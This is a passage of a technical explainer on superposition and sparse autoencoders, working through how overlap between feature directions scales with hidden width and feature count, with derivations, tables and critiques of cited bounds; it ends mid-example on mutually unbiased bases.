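# Superposition and sparse autoencoders: how interference between feature directions scales with hidden dimension and feature count

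## Features, directions and interference

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents many properties of an input along overlapping directions, in a space with too few dimensions to keep them all apart. Because the directions overlap, anyone who reads one property from the network's internal state also picks up a little of the others, an effect researchers call interference. This matters to interpretability research, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal numbers. The amount of interference depends on the number of dimensions, the number of properties that share them, and how many of those properties are present at once.

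A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers called the activation vector, h. The length of the list is the hidden dimension, D, which is in the thousands in large language models. Where the layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, researchers call the coordinates neurons. Many neurons do not stand for one recognisable thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition is the leading explanation for such neurons. The current vocabulary for it comes largely from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in tiny networks trained on artificial data.

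### The activation as a sum of features

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents with a value. A more precise definition is difficult. Elhage and colleagues point out that "any function of the input" is too broad, since "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. "Any property a human understands" is too narrow, because a protein-folding model might discover a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They settle, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. The choice of definition affects any claim about how many features a real network has, but not the arithmetic of interference.

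Most features are zero on most inputs, a property called sparsity. For example, few passages of text concern Martin Luther King, and few patches of an image contain a dog's head. N is the number of features that share the layer, and k is the number that are nonzero, or active, on one input. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses an artificial test bed with N = 16,384 features in D = 768 dimensions, about 21 features per dimension. On average, 34 features (0.2%) are active on one input.

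The standard model of the activation vector is additive. Feature j has a value fⱼ on the current input and a feature direction wⱼ, a vector of length 1 in the D-dimensional space. The activation is the sum of all the directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

h = Σⱼ fⱼwⱼ, with j running from 1 to N.

The values themselves may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input. Only the last step, from values to activation, is linear.

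The linear representation hypothesis says that trained networks work this way. Elhage and colleagues find it plausible because linear operations make up most of a network's arithmetic, and because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis in particular cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recounts that researchers have repeatedly found single directions that predict sentiment, gender or truthfulness, and that pushing the activation along those directions changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

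*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which linear directions represent all features, from a weak form, in which they represent some, and collects counterexamples to the strong form. For instance, language models represent the days of the week around a circle. But a circle alone doesn't disprove the strong form. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of the words that occur in Wikipedia text. The twelve month names formed a ring because of the calendar pattern in which months occur together, even though each was an ordinary feature with one direction. The strong form still looks untenable for language models, but superposition needs only the weak form, because only the features under study must be linear.

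### Why extra directions must overlap

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A layer with D = 2 can be drawn as a sheet of paper, with directions as arrows. An arrow pointing east and another pointing north are perpendicular, so moving along one changes nothing along the other. Any third arrow has a nonzero overlap with at least one of them. If it points north-east, its overlap with each is 0.71.

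The same holds in any number of dimensions. D mutually perpendicular directions span the whole space, so no further direction can be perpendicular to all of them, and overlap is unavoidable once N exceeds D. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared overlaps of any further direction with those D directions add up to exactly 1. In a wider layer, this total can be spread over more directions, so each overlap can be smaller. If it is shared equally among 768 directions, the overlap with each is only 0.036. The typical overlap between random directions also scales as the inverse square root of D.

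To see what overlap does to a reading, take the simplest way of estimating feature i from the activation, the dot-product readout, which projects h onto the feature's own direction wᵢ. Substituting the sum for h gives

wᵢ·h = Σⱼ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ.

The first term is the desired value, since a unit vector's dot product with itself is 1. The rest is interference, the sum of every other feature's value times its overlap with feature i. Inactive features have value zero, so this sum has at most k nonzero terms, however large N is. Positive terms raise the reading and negative terms lower it. Interference occasionally helps, as Prieto and colleagues found for words that tend to appear together, such as "December" and "Christmas", where an overlap between their directions lets each contribute to the correct reading of the other.

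A feature can be read along a direction other than its own. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the direction that represents a feature from the probe vector that reads it. Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" lies 60° away, along (0.5, 0.87). Their overlap is 0.5, so reading "cat" along its own direction also picks up half the value of "happy". The probe (1, −0.58) is perpendicular to "happy" and reads "cat" perfectly. This works because there are only two features in two dimensions. When N is greater than D, reading every feature perfectly with linear probes would require solving for N independent unknowns from D linear equations, which is impossible. Better probes can reduce or move the interference, but they cannot eliminate it for all combinations of values.

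### Three directions at 120 degrees

As well as projections, most networks contain a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. This considerably changes the effect of interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how, using three features in two dimensions, an arrangement that also appears in trained toy models. The directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each 120° from the other two, so every overlap is −0.5. Feature values are never negative. The table shows the results for four inputs.

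| Feature values | Activation h | Dot-product readouts | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2, 0.5, 0 | (1.75, 0.43) | 1.75, −0.5, −1.25 | 1.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it interferes only with the readings of the absent features. This interference is always negative, so the ReLU sets those readings to zero and the result is exact, however strong the active feature is. When two features are equally active, the output identifies the right pair but gives each feature half its true strength. If one of the two is more than twice as strong as the other, the weaker one reads as zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can recover the features from it.

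Sparsity makes the errors in the table rare, because they occur only when at least two features are active. If each feature is active independently with probability 1%, one or more are active on about 3% of inputs, but two or more on only 0.03%. Positive overlaps are more troublesome than these negative ones because a ReLU lets positive interference through. Elhage and colleagues note that a network can subtract a small constant before the ReLU, which removes small positive interference but also shrinks genuine values.

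### What counts as superposition

Prieto and colleagues give a definition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. The second condition excludes sets of overlapping directions from which the values can't be recovered, but whether a set meets the definition then depends on which decoders are allowed.

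A nonlinear decoder can recover features much better than a linear one, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. Two on-or-off features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) read both features correctly unless both are on. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, this decoder explains 99% of the variance of each. The best linear decoder explains only half, however rare the features become. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

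Superposition is defined in terms of directions, not neurons, which distinguishes it from polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Suppose two features in two dimensions point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so each neuron looks polysemantic when inspected alone. But the two directions are still perpendicular, just rotated 45° from the neuron axes, so their overlap is zero and a dot-product readout recovers each feature's value exactly.

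Neurons can also become polysemantic for reasons other than superposition and rotation. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* considers a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y, by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y. Its neurons respond to both inputs because the computation mixes them, even though there are no more features than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues imagine one on-or-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. The model's loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training would favour the mixed neuron, although nothing downstream could then tell which of the two features was present. Polysemantic neurons are therefore expected under superposition, but counting them does not establish that N exceeds D.

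### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model the feature directions are there to inspect. In a language model they are unknown, and the most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained on activations collected from the first. It works in two steps:

z = σ(E(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Vz + c

The encoder, E, has one row for each latent, the SAE's name for a hidden unit. Each row is a direction that detects: the SAE takes its dot product with the activation, adds that latent's entry of the bias b, and applies a nonlinear function σ that leaves most latents at zero. The decoder, V, has one column per latent, a direction that writes. The SAE adds up the columns of the active latents, scaled by their values z, and adds an offset c to give a reconstruction ĥ of the original activation. Training minimises the loss

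‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z),

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty S on activity, weighted by λ. In the original design S is the sum of the latents' absolute values. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest latents on each input.

If the additive model holds and training goes well, decoder columns should line up with feature directions. The experimenter chooses the number of latents, so it does not measure N. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons.

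Overlap affects an SAE because its encoder computes dot products, each of which gives a feature's value plus interference. For example, an active feature might have value 5 and overlap by 0.1 with an absent feature. If the absent feature's latent reads along that feature's own direction, it receives 0.5. A threshold high enough to keep that latent at zero will also miss the feature when it is present with a value below 0.5. Slower methods that search for the best sparse explanation of each activation can do better, but Bricken and colleagues avoided them because they worried that such methods might recover features the network cannot access.

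Low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE's latents match the network's features, and SAEs of different sizes often learn different latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this variation is compatible with a fixed underlying set of features. They prove that if activations are exact sparse sums of features in varied enough combinations, any smaller set of directions that describes them must sometimes use at least twice as many features on one input. From related results, they predict that larger SAEs should keep the common features found by smaller ones and add rarer ones. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. This agreement is encouraging for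 the linear representation hypothesis, though some of it could come from the SAEs' shared training objective.

### Fitting, reading and using

Statements about how many features a layer can "hold" often run together three questions with very different answers.

Only D directions can be mutually perpendicular, but if a small fixed overlap is allowed, the number that fit grows exponentially with D. This count doesn't account for how many features are active at once. The three arrows at 120° are spread as far apart as three arrows on a page can be, but they still cancel when all three features are equally active.

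The number of feature values that can be read from an activation depends on the decoder and on k, the maximum number of features active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order k² log N, where N is the total number of features, is enough for one fixed linear readout to stay within a given error on every such input, and that nearly this much is necessary. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation can work with a width of order k log(N/k). Doubling k roughly quadruples the width needed for a linear readout but only about doubles it for the search. Both widths grow only logarithmically with N, which is why N can be so large.

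How many features a network can use depends on computation, because later layers have to build new features out of the stored ones. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks that compute "both of these are present" for chosen pairs of features. With fixed depth and numerical precision, a design of width D that is flexible enough to produce these outputs in any order can compute at most about D²/log D of them, whereas storage alone allows an exponential number of features. A single specialised computation may need a smaller network than this limit implies. Being able to read a feature linearly from a network also doesn't show that the network uses it, because a suitable one-layer network with random weights makes all such pairs linearly readable without any training.

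## How overlap between random directions depends on width and feature count

Random directions are the natural baseline for interference because they need no design, their overlaps follow exact formulas, and a network's weights are close to random when training starts. Drawing D independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1 gives a random direction, with every direction equally likely.

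### The typical overlap

The overlap u·v between two random unit vectors in D dimensions has mean zero and a typical size (root mean square) of 1/√D. Rotating the space changes no angles, so we can rotate it until u points along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of v, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is zero. The squares of v's D coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/D. The variance of the overlap is therefore exactly 1/D.

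The typical overlap between two random directions, 1/√D, is 0.036 at D = 768, 0.016 at D = 4,096 and 0.011 at D = 8,192. Halving it takes four times the width. It doesn't depend on the feature count N, because adding directions doesn't change the angle between two existing ones. The expected cosine similarity of two random vectors is zero, and its average absolute value is about 0.80/√D, or 0.029 at D = 768, although *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) describes 1/√D as the expected value.

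To find how often much larger overlaps occur, we need the whole distribution. The unit vectors whose first coordinate equals x form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − x²), and the area of that sphere shrinks quickly as x moves away from zero. Working this through gives the density of a single overlap, which Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, state as

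g(x) = C (1 − x²)^((D−3)/2), for x between −1 and 1,

where the constant C makes the total probability 1. Equivalently, the squared overlap follows a Beta(1/2, (D−1)/2) distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is 1/D, as above, and its variance is 2(D−1)/(D²(D+2)), or roughly 2/D².

When D is large, (1 − x²)^(D/2) is close to e^(−Dx²/2), so the overlap approximately follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√D. In plots by Cai and colleagues, the rescaled curve is already close to normal at D = 5. At D = 768, about 95% of overlaps lie within ±0.072. About 0.55% exceed 0.1 in absolute value, and about two in a hundred million exceed 0.2.

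Squared overlaps in trained models also roughly follow the 1/D law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured these overlaps in the output matrices of four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

### Each direction's closest neighbour

In a layer with thousands or millions of features, each feature will overlap with a few others by much more than the typical amount. SynthSAEBench, for example, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. If their directions were random, each feature would overlap on average with about 90 others by more than 0.1, with 0.5 by more than 0.15, and with 0.0004 by more than 0.2. A feature's largest overlap would therefore usually be near 0.15.

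The general formula comes from the same count. The chance that one given overlap exceeds x in size is roughly e^(−Dx²/2), so a direction has about N e^(−Dx²/2) neighbours beyond x. The closest one lies about where this number falls to 1:

N e^(−Dx²/2) = 1, which gives x = √(2 ln N / D).

All the directions are drawn in the same way, so this also estimates the mean max overlap, which is the average of every direction's largest overlap. In the example, the estimate is 0.16, more than four times the typical overlap of 0.036. An active feature with value 5 shifts the reading of a typical absent feature up or down by around 0.18, and that of its closest neighbour by around 0.75.

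A feature's largest overlap with any other feature grows only as the square root of log N because the tail of the bell curve is so thin. Raising the overlap threshold from 0.15 to 0.2 cuts the expected number of neighbours above it by a factor of more than a thousand, so a thousand times as many features would raise the largest overlap by only about 0.05.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an exact calculation in an appendix to their benchmark paper. Write F for the cumulative distribution of the squared overlap, so that F(x²) is the chance that one overlap is no larger than x. The chance that all N − 1 neighbours of a direction stay within x is

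F(x²)^(N−1).

This needs no approximation: once one direction is fixed, its overlaps with the others are independent of each other. Averaging gives

mean max overlap = ∫ [1 − F(x²)^(N−1)] dx, with x running from 0 to 1,

which a computer can evaluate for trillions of features without simulating any of them. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions the result is 0.149. This agrees with the value of about 0.15 that the paper reports for the benchmark, whose directions start out random and then go through a short optimisation that pushes them apart slightly. The simple formula comes out about 7% too high here, because the true tail probability is smaller than e^(−Dx²/2) by a slowly changing factor.

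### A missing factor of two

The same appendix also gives a simple approximation, √(ln N / D), which omits the 2 in √(2 ln N / D). For the benchmark, this gives 0.11, well below the paper's own figure of 0.15. Including the 2 gives 0.16.

Another number in the appendix also suggests that the printed formula is missing a factor of 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that even with N = 10¹³, the mean max overlap falls below 0.1 once D reaches 6,000. The formula with the 2 predicts this crossing at 5,987 dimensions, the exact integral at about 5,600, and the printed formula at about 2,993. So the error seems to affect only the printed approximation, not the curves computed from the integral. But anyone who uses the printed formula to choose a width will choose one about half as large as they need.

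The paper also overstates how much the feature count matters when it says that multiplying N by 100 adds √(ln 100), about 2.1, to the numerator. The logarithms add inside the square root, so going from 16,384 features to 1.6 million raises √(ln N) from 3.1 to 3.8, an increase of 0.7. With the corrected formula, the mean max overlap at D = 768 rises from 0.16 to 0.19, or by 21%. This correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that width matters far more than feature count. Doubling D lowers the mean max overlap by as much as replacing N with its square root, for example going from a trillion features to a million.

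### Overlaps at realistic widths

The table gives the mean maximum overlap between random directions, calculated from the exact integral. The widths are those of GPT-2 small (768), Llama 3.2 1B (2,048), Llama 3.1 8B (4,096) and Llama 3.1 70B (8,192).

| Feature count N | D = 768 | D = 2,048 | D = 4,096 | D = 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁴ | 0.144 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| 10⁶ | 0.179 | 0.110 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
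| 10⁹ | 0.221 | 0.136 | 0.097 | 0.068 |
| 10¹³ | 0.267 | 0.165 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| *Typical overlap, any N* | *0.036* | *0.022* | *0.016* | *0.011* |

The formula √(2 ln N / D) is about 7% higher than these values at N = 10⁴ and 3% to 5% higher at N = 10¹³, which is close enough for most purposes.

Increasing the number of features a billionfold, down a column, less than doubles the mean max overlap. Going from 768 to 8,192 dimensions, across a row, divides it by a little over three. As a result, ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions have a lower mean max overlap than ten thousand in 768.

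Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use comparisons like this to argue that their benchmark is crowded enough to be realistic, because its features overlap more than trillions of features would at the width of a modern language model. For ten trillion random directions, this holds in any layer wider than about 2,500 dimensions. They also describe the benchmark as roughly equivalent to a billion features in about 2,000 dimensions. This comparison is less exact, because a billion random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a mean max overlap of 0.136, and reaching the benchmark's 0.149 would take about 40 billion.

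Overlap differs by only 0.013 between 1 billion and 40 billion features. Because overlap grows so slowly with N, a network can store many more features with little added interference, but N is hard to estimate from overlap. Even if a real model's features were randomly placed, a tiny error in measuring their overlaps would change the inferred feature count many times over.

### The largest overlap in the whole set

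The mean max overlap describes the average direction's closest neighbour. Some directions are less lucky, and the coherence of the set, its largest overlap between any two directions, is noticeably higher. There are about N²/2 pairs. Repeating the earlier count with N²/2 in place of N gives

coherence ≈ √(4 ln N / D),

which is √2 times the formula for the mean max overlap. The two tend to get confused, since both describe a "worst" overlap and both scale in the same way.

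Cai and colleagues prove a sharper version. When ln N is at most of the order of √D, D times the square of the largest positive overlap is close to 4 ln N − ln ln N, plus a random term whose distribution approaches a fixed limit. Overlaps that share a direction are not all independent, so the proof must show that the dependence is too weak to affect this result. For random directions at the benchmark's size, the leading formula gives a coherence of 0.22. The Beta law gives a typical coherence of about 0.21, compared with a mean max overlap of 0.149.

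Simulations give a somewhat smaller constant than 4. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) generated sets of random vectors at a range of sizes and widths and found that the coherence, meaning the overlap of the worst pair, closely fit √(3.03 ln N / D). But for each size, Guha made 1,000 draws and kept the one with the lowest coherence, which makes the constant smaller. The Beta law predicts this effect too. For 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions, the best of 1,000 draws should have a coherence of about 0.195, which corresponds to a constant of 3.0. A network that starts from a single random draw will usually have a slightly higher coherence than Guha's fit gives.

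All of these formulas assume that ln N is small compared with D. If ln N instead grows in proportion to D, with a fixed ratio β, Cai and colleagues show that the coherence approaches √(1 − e^(−4β)) rather than shrinking as the layer gets wider. If N grows faster still, the closest pair eventually points in nearly the same direction. In language models, ln N is much smaller than D. Even ten trillion features in 768 dimensions give a β of only 0.04. In that case, the simple formula gives a coherence of 0.39 and the limit gives 0.38.

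### How many directions fit at a given tolerance

The formulas can also be turned around. Suppose we choose a tolerance e, the largest overlap we are prepared to accept, and want to know how many random directions a layer can hold. If it is enough for the mean max overlap to equal e, solving e = √(2 ln N / D) for N gives

N ≈ exp(De²/2).

If every single pair has to stay below e, the coherence formula gives a much smaller number:

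N ≈ exp(De²/4).

*Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) estimates how many random vectors can be added one at a time before a conflict becomes likely. When m vectors are already in place, the chance that the next one conflicts with any of them is at most about m e^(−De²/2). The sum of these chances over N vectors is about (N²/2) e^(−De²/2), which stays small only while N is below roughly exp(De²/4), the square root of the first count.

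At a tolerance of 0.1, the two counts are as follows.

| Width D | Mean max overlap of 0.1 | Every pair below 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 47 | 7 |
| 2,048 | 28,000 | 170 |
| 4,096 | 8 × 10⁸ | 28,000 |
| 8,192 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁸ |

The entries for D = 768 are correct for random directions, although they look far too low for a layer that has room for 768 perpendicular ones. Random vectors aren't chosen to avoid each other, and at this width 0.1 is only 2.8 times the typical overlap, so it takes only a few dozen neighbours before one exceeds it. The exact integral gives a somewhat higher limit than the formula, about 110 directions, which is still far fewer than 768. (At D = 4,096 it gives about 4 billion instead of 800 million.) Deliberately chosen directions can number more than 768 if small overlaps are allowed. Luisto points out that one can add two vectors to the 768 coordinate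 axes, one with all its entries equal and another whose entries alternate in sign. These two are perpendicular to each other, and neither overlaps with any axis by more than 0.04.

At widths above about 1,460, more random directions than coordinate axes fit within an overlap tolerance of 0.1, if the tolerance applies to the mean maximum overlap. If it applies to every pair, the threshold is about 3,230. The number of random directions that fit grows exponentially with width, so doubling the width squares it.

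### What "exponentially many" means

Papers on superposition often say that a space has room for exponentially many almost perpendicular directions. For example, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) states that the number "scales exponentially with dimensionality", so a model can store vastly more features than dimensions with relatively low interference. It doesn't give a tolerance. *Math for AI safety* (2026) does, and puts the number at e^(Ω(ε²D)), where ε is the tolerance and Ω means "at least some constant times". The formula doesn't specify that constant, which is needed to calculate the number for a particular layer.

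For a fixed tolerance, the number of directions grows exponentially with D, at a rate proportional to the square of the tolerance. With a mean max overlap of 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies the count by e^0.005, or about 0.5% growth, so doubling the count takes 139 more dimensions. With 0.2, the rate is four times as high, and even 768 dimensions can hold nearly 5 million random directions. With 0.01, the rate is a hundred times lower than with 0.1, and doubling takes nearly 14,000 dimensions. At that tolerance, the formula gives fewer than two directions for a layer of 8,192 dimensions, because the typical overlap between two random directions at that width is 0.011, which already exceeds the tolerance.

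The number of directions that fit depends on how the tolerance e compares with 1/√D. If e = c/√D, the count is exp(c²/2) whatever the width. A wider layer can therefore hold exponentially more features at the same overlap or the same number at a smaller overlap, but it can't get the full benefit of both. At a tolerance of 0.1, c is 2.8 for D = 768 and 6.4 for D = 4,096, so the count rises from 47 directions to 800 million.

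How a tolerance is defined matters as much as its value. Guha estimated a tolerance for Llama 2 7B from the overlaps between its token embeddings, the vectors that stand for the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. The estimate is the mean overlap plus two standard deviations, or 0.0645. At that tolerance, the fitted formula for the worst pair allows only 277 random vectors, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha concludes that training must have packed the embeddings far more efficiently than chance. But in a bell-shaped distribution, about 2% of pairs exceed the mean plus two standard deviations, while the formula allows no pair to exceed the tolerance. The mismatch is no evidence of efficient packing, because either 277 or 32,000 random vectors at this width would have a mean plus two standard deviations of 0.031, well within the tolerance.

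*Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) traces the discovery of exponentially large sets of almost perpendicular vectors to Kainen and Kůrková in 1993, with later work showing that random sets have the property too. According to *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021), Kainen and Kůrková also proved that at least exp(De²/2) vectors can keep every pair's overlap within e. This is larger than the exp(De²/4) figure for a random draw because their bound is for the best possible set. A larger set can be built by drawing directions one at a time and discarding any that land too close to one already kept. Each kept direction rules out only about exp(−De²/2) of the sphere, so there is space for another until roughly exp(De²/2) are in place.

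### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Many accounts of superposition, including those of Guha and *Math for AI safety*, derive the exponential count from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result from 1984 about compressing data. In the form that Luisto uses, it says that any N points, in a space of any dimension, have a linear map into D dimensions that changes every squared distance between them by a factor of at most 1 ± δ, provided that

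D > 8 ln N / δ².

The required width depends on the logarithm of the number of points and not at all on the dimension they started in.

To get from distances to overlaps, start with N perpendicular unit vectors in N dimensions and include the origin as an extra point. The map keeps each vector's squared length between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, since that is its squared distance from the origin. It also keeps the squared distance between any two of them, originally 2, between 2(1 − δ) and 2(1 + δ). The dot product of two vectors a and b follows from these quantities:

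a·b = (‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − ‖a − b‖²)/2.

The dot product of any two of these vectors is zero before the map and at most 2δ in size afterwards. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 raises the limit slightly, to 2δ/(1 − δ). So the lemma turns N perpendicular directions into N almost perpendicular ones in a much smaller space.

The lemma has the right form, with ln N proportional to De², but it gives a poor estimate of how many features a real layer can hold. Luisto calculates that in 768 dimensions it guarantees only 13 vectors with overlaps below 1/3. Luisto also finds that, at a tolerance of 0.1, it guarantees more vectors than dimensions only once D reaches 29,748, which is wider than any model listed in the survey. These figures are slightly generous, since using the full limit of 2δ/(1 − δ) gives 6 vectors and a width of about 37,000.

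By contrast, exp(De²/4) gives about 2 billion random directions in 768 dimensions with every pairwise overlap below 1/3. Most of the difference comes from the constants. An overlap of e needs a δ of about e/2, so the lemma's exponent is about De²/32, an eighth of the exponent for directly drawn vectors. Other published proofs have constants as large as 200 in place of the 8, which would weaken the guarantee further. The lemma also guarantees much more than superposition requires, since it preserves distances within any set of points, while features need only some set of nearly perpendicular directions.

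## Whether arranged directions overlap less than random ones

Directions can be arranged so that their largest overlaps are much smaller than those of random directions, so a network might place its features better than chance would. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, one explicit arrangement has no overlap above 0.0625, while random directions have a mean max overlap of 0.149. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state that, at practical widths, the best possible arrangement has essentially the same mean max overlap as a random one. This example contradicts their claim about the largest overlaps, though they are right that arrangement barely changes typical ones.

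### The total overlap

Write the dot products of N unit vectors in an N-by-N table G, with wᵢ·wⱼ in row i and column j. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of G add up to N. At most D of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the vectors lie in D dimensions. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared entries of G. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, so the squared entries add up to at least D × (N/D)² = N²/D. Subtracting the N diagonal entries leaves the bound that Shi and colleagues give:

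Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ N(N − D)/D.

Equality holds when all D eigenvalues equal N/D. The vectors then form a tight frame, meaning that the squared projections of any vector x onto them add up to a fixed multiple of ‖x‖² (Ambrus 2014, *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames*). The three arrows at 120° are an example. Each of the six ordered pairs has a squared overlap of 0.25, for a total of 1.5, which matches the formula's 3 × 1/2.

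Dividing by N gives the average total per direction, which is at least N/D − 1, where N/D is the overcompleteness ratio. For random directions, the expected total is (N − 1)/D. This exceeds the lower bound by just under 1, regardless of N. When N is twice D, reaching the lower bound roughly halves the total, from about 2 to 1. At the benchmark's size, it reduces the total by only 5%, from 21.3 to 20.3. Random directions are therefore close to optimal by this measure once N is many times D.

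Tight frames are also easy to find. Benedetto and Fickus proved in 2003 that they exist for every N ≥ D, as recounted in *Frame potential for finite dimensional Banach spaces* (Chávez-Domínguez, Freeman and Kornelson, 2018). Benedetto and Fickus treated the sum of all squared dot products as a kind of energy, the frame potential. Their main result, described in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (2021), is that this energy has no spurious local minima, so an optimiser moving steadily downhill should not get stuck at a poor arrangement.

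Chanin and Garriga-Alonso optimise their benchmark's directions by minimising this same energy plus a term that keeps the vectors at length 1. At best, this could lower the typical overlap from 0.0361 to 0.0352. It therefore provides no evidence about how far a method aimed at the largest overlaps could reduce them.

A low total squared overlap does not guarantee a low maximum overlap. For example, including each of the D coordinate axes twice gives a tight frame with the lowest possible total for that many vectors, but every vector has an overlap of 1 with its copy.

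### The Welch bound

The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one. Dividing the total by the N(N − 1) ordered pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

coherence ≥ √((N − D)/(D(N − 1))).

Lloyd Welch published this bound in 1974. It came from communications engineering, where several transmitters share a channel and each receiver must pick out one signal. Welch and Scholtz (1976) describe it in *Research in Communication Theory* as a "relatively tight lower bound" on the largest correlation within a set of signals.

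For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the lower bound on coherence is 0.035, while random directions have a coherence of about 0.21. A better arrangement could therefore reduce coherence at most about sixfold, but the bound doesn't show that any arrangement achieves this.

A set meets the Welch bound exactly only if it is an equiangular tight frame, which is a tight frame in which every pair has the same absolute overlap. The three arrows at 120° are one example, with absolute overlaps of 0.5. The six long diagonals of a regular icosahedron are another, in three dimensions, with absolute overlaps of 0.447.

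As Liu and colleagues note, equiangular tight frames in real space can have at most D(D + 1)/2 vectors. This limit follows from considering, for each direction w, the matrix wwᵀ that projects onto it. These matrices lie in the space of symmetric D-by-D matrices, which has D(D + 1)/2 dimensions. If every overlap has the same size κ < 1, any two of the projection matrices have a dot product of κ², and each has a dot product of 1 with itself. Matrices with these dot products are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the space has dimensions.

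At D = 768 this limit is 295,296, far above the benchmark's 16,384. But equiangular tight frames exist only for some combinations of N and D. In real space, unless N = D + 1 or N = 2D, the reciprocal of the overlap must be an odd integer. At the benchmark's size the reciprocal would be 28.4, so no arrangement reaches the Welch bound exactly.

### What the packing argument proves

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso base their claim on "spherical packing bounds", which limit how many caps fit on a sphere. The usual argument surrounds each direction with a cap containing every point whose overlap with it exceeds x. In high dimensions such a cap covers a fraction of about (1 − x²)^(D/2) of the sphere. Setting the total area of N caps equal to that of the sphere gives

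x = √(1 − N^(−2/D)) ≈ √(2 ln N / D).

This is the same as the formula for the mean maximum overlap of random directions, so random placement already seems optimal.

But like the method of adding directions one at a time, the argument shows only that sets with a coherence of about √(2 ln N / D) exist. Sets with lower coherence may exist too, because the total area of the caps doesn't limit the number of directions. Two directions can each lie outside the other's cap even when the caps overlap.

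Proving that a lower overlap is impossible requires caps that don't intersect, so their angular radius must be halved. Nearly perpendicular directions are about 90° apart, so each cap has a radius of about 45° and covers around 2^(−D/2) of the sphere. The caps run out of room when N approaches 2^(D/2), which is about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ at D = 768. For 16,384 directions, the argument shows only that the largest overlap is at least −0.95, which rules out nothing. The paper restricts its claim to N far below 2^D, but on a logarithmic scale the packing bound is uninformative for nearly all N up to 2^(D/2).

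### Half a million directions in 1,024 dimensions

Some explicit arrangements come very close to the Welch bound. They consist of mutually unbiased bases, which are sets of D perpendicular directions chosen so that any two directions from different sets overlap by exactly 1/√D in absolute value.

In four dimensions there are three such bases:

- the coordinate axes;
- (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), each divided by 2;
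- the same four vectors with the sign of the last coordinate flipped.

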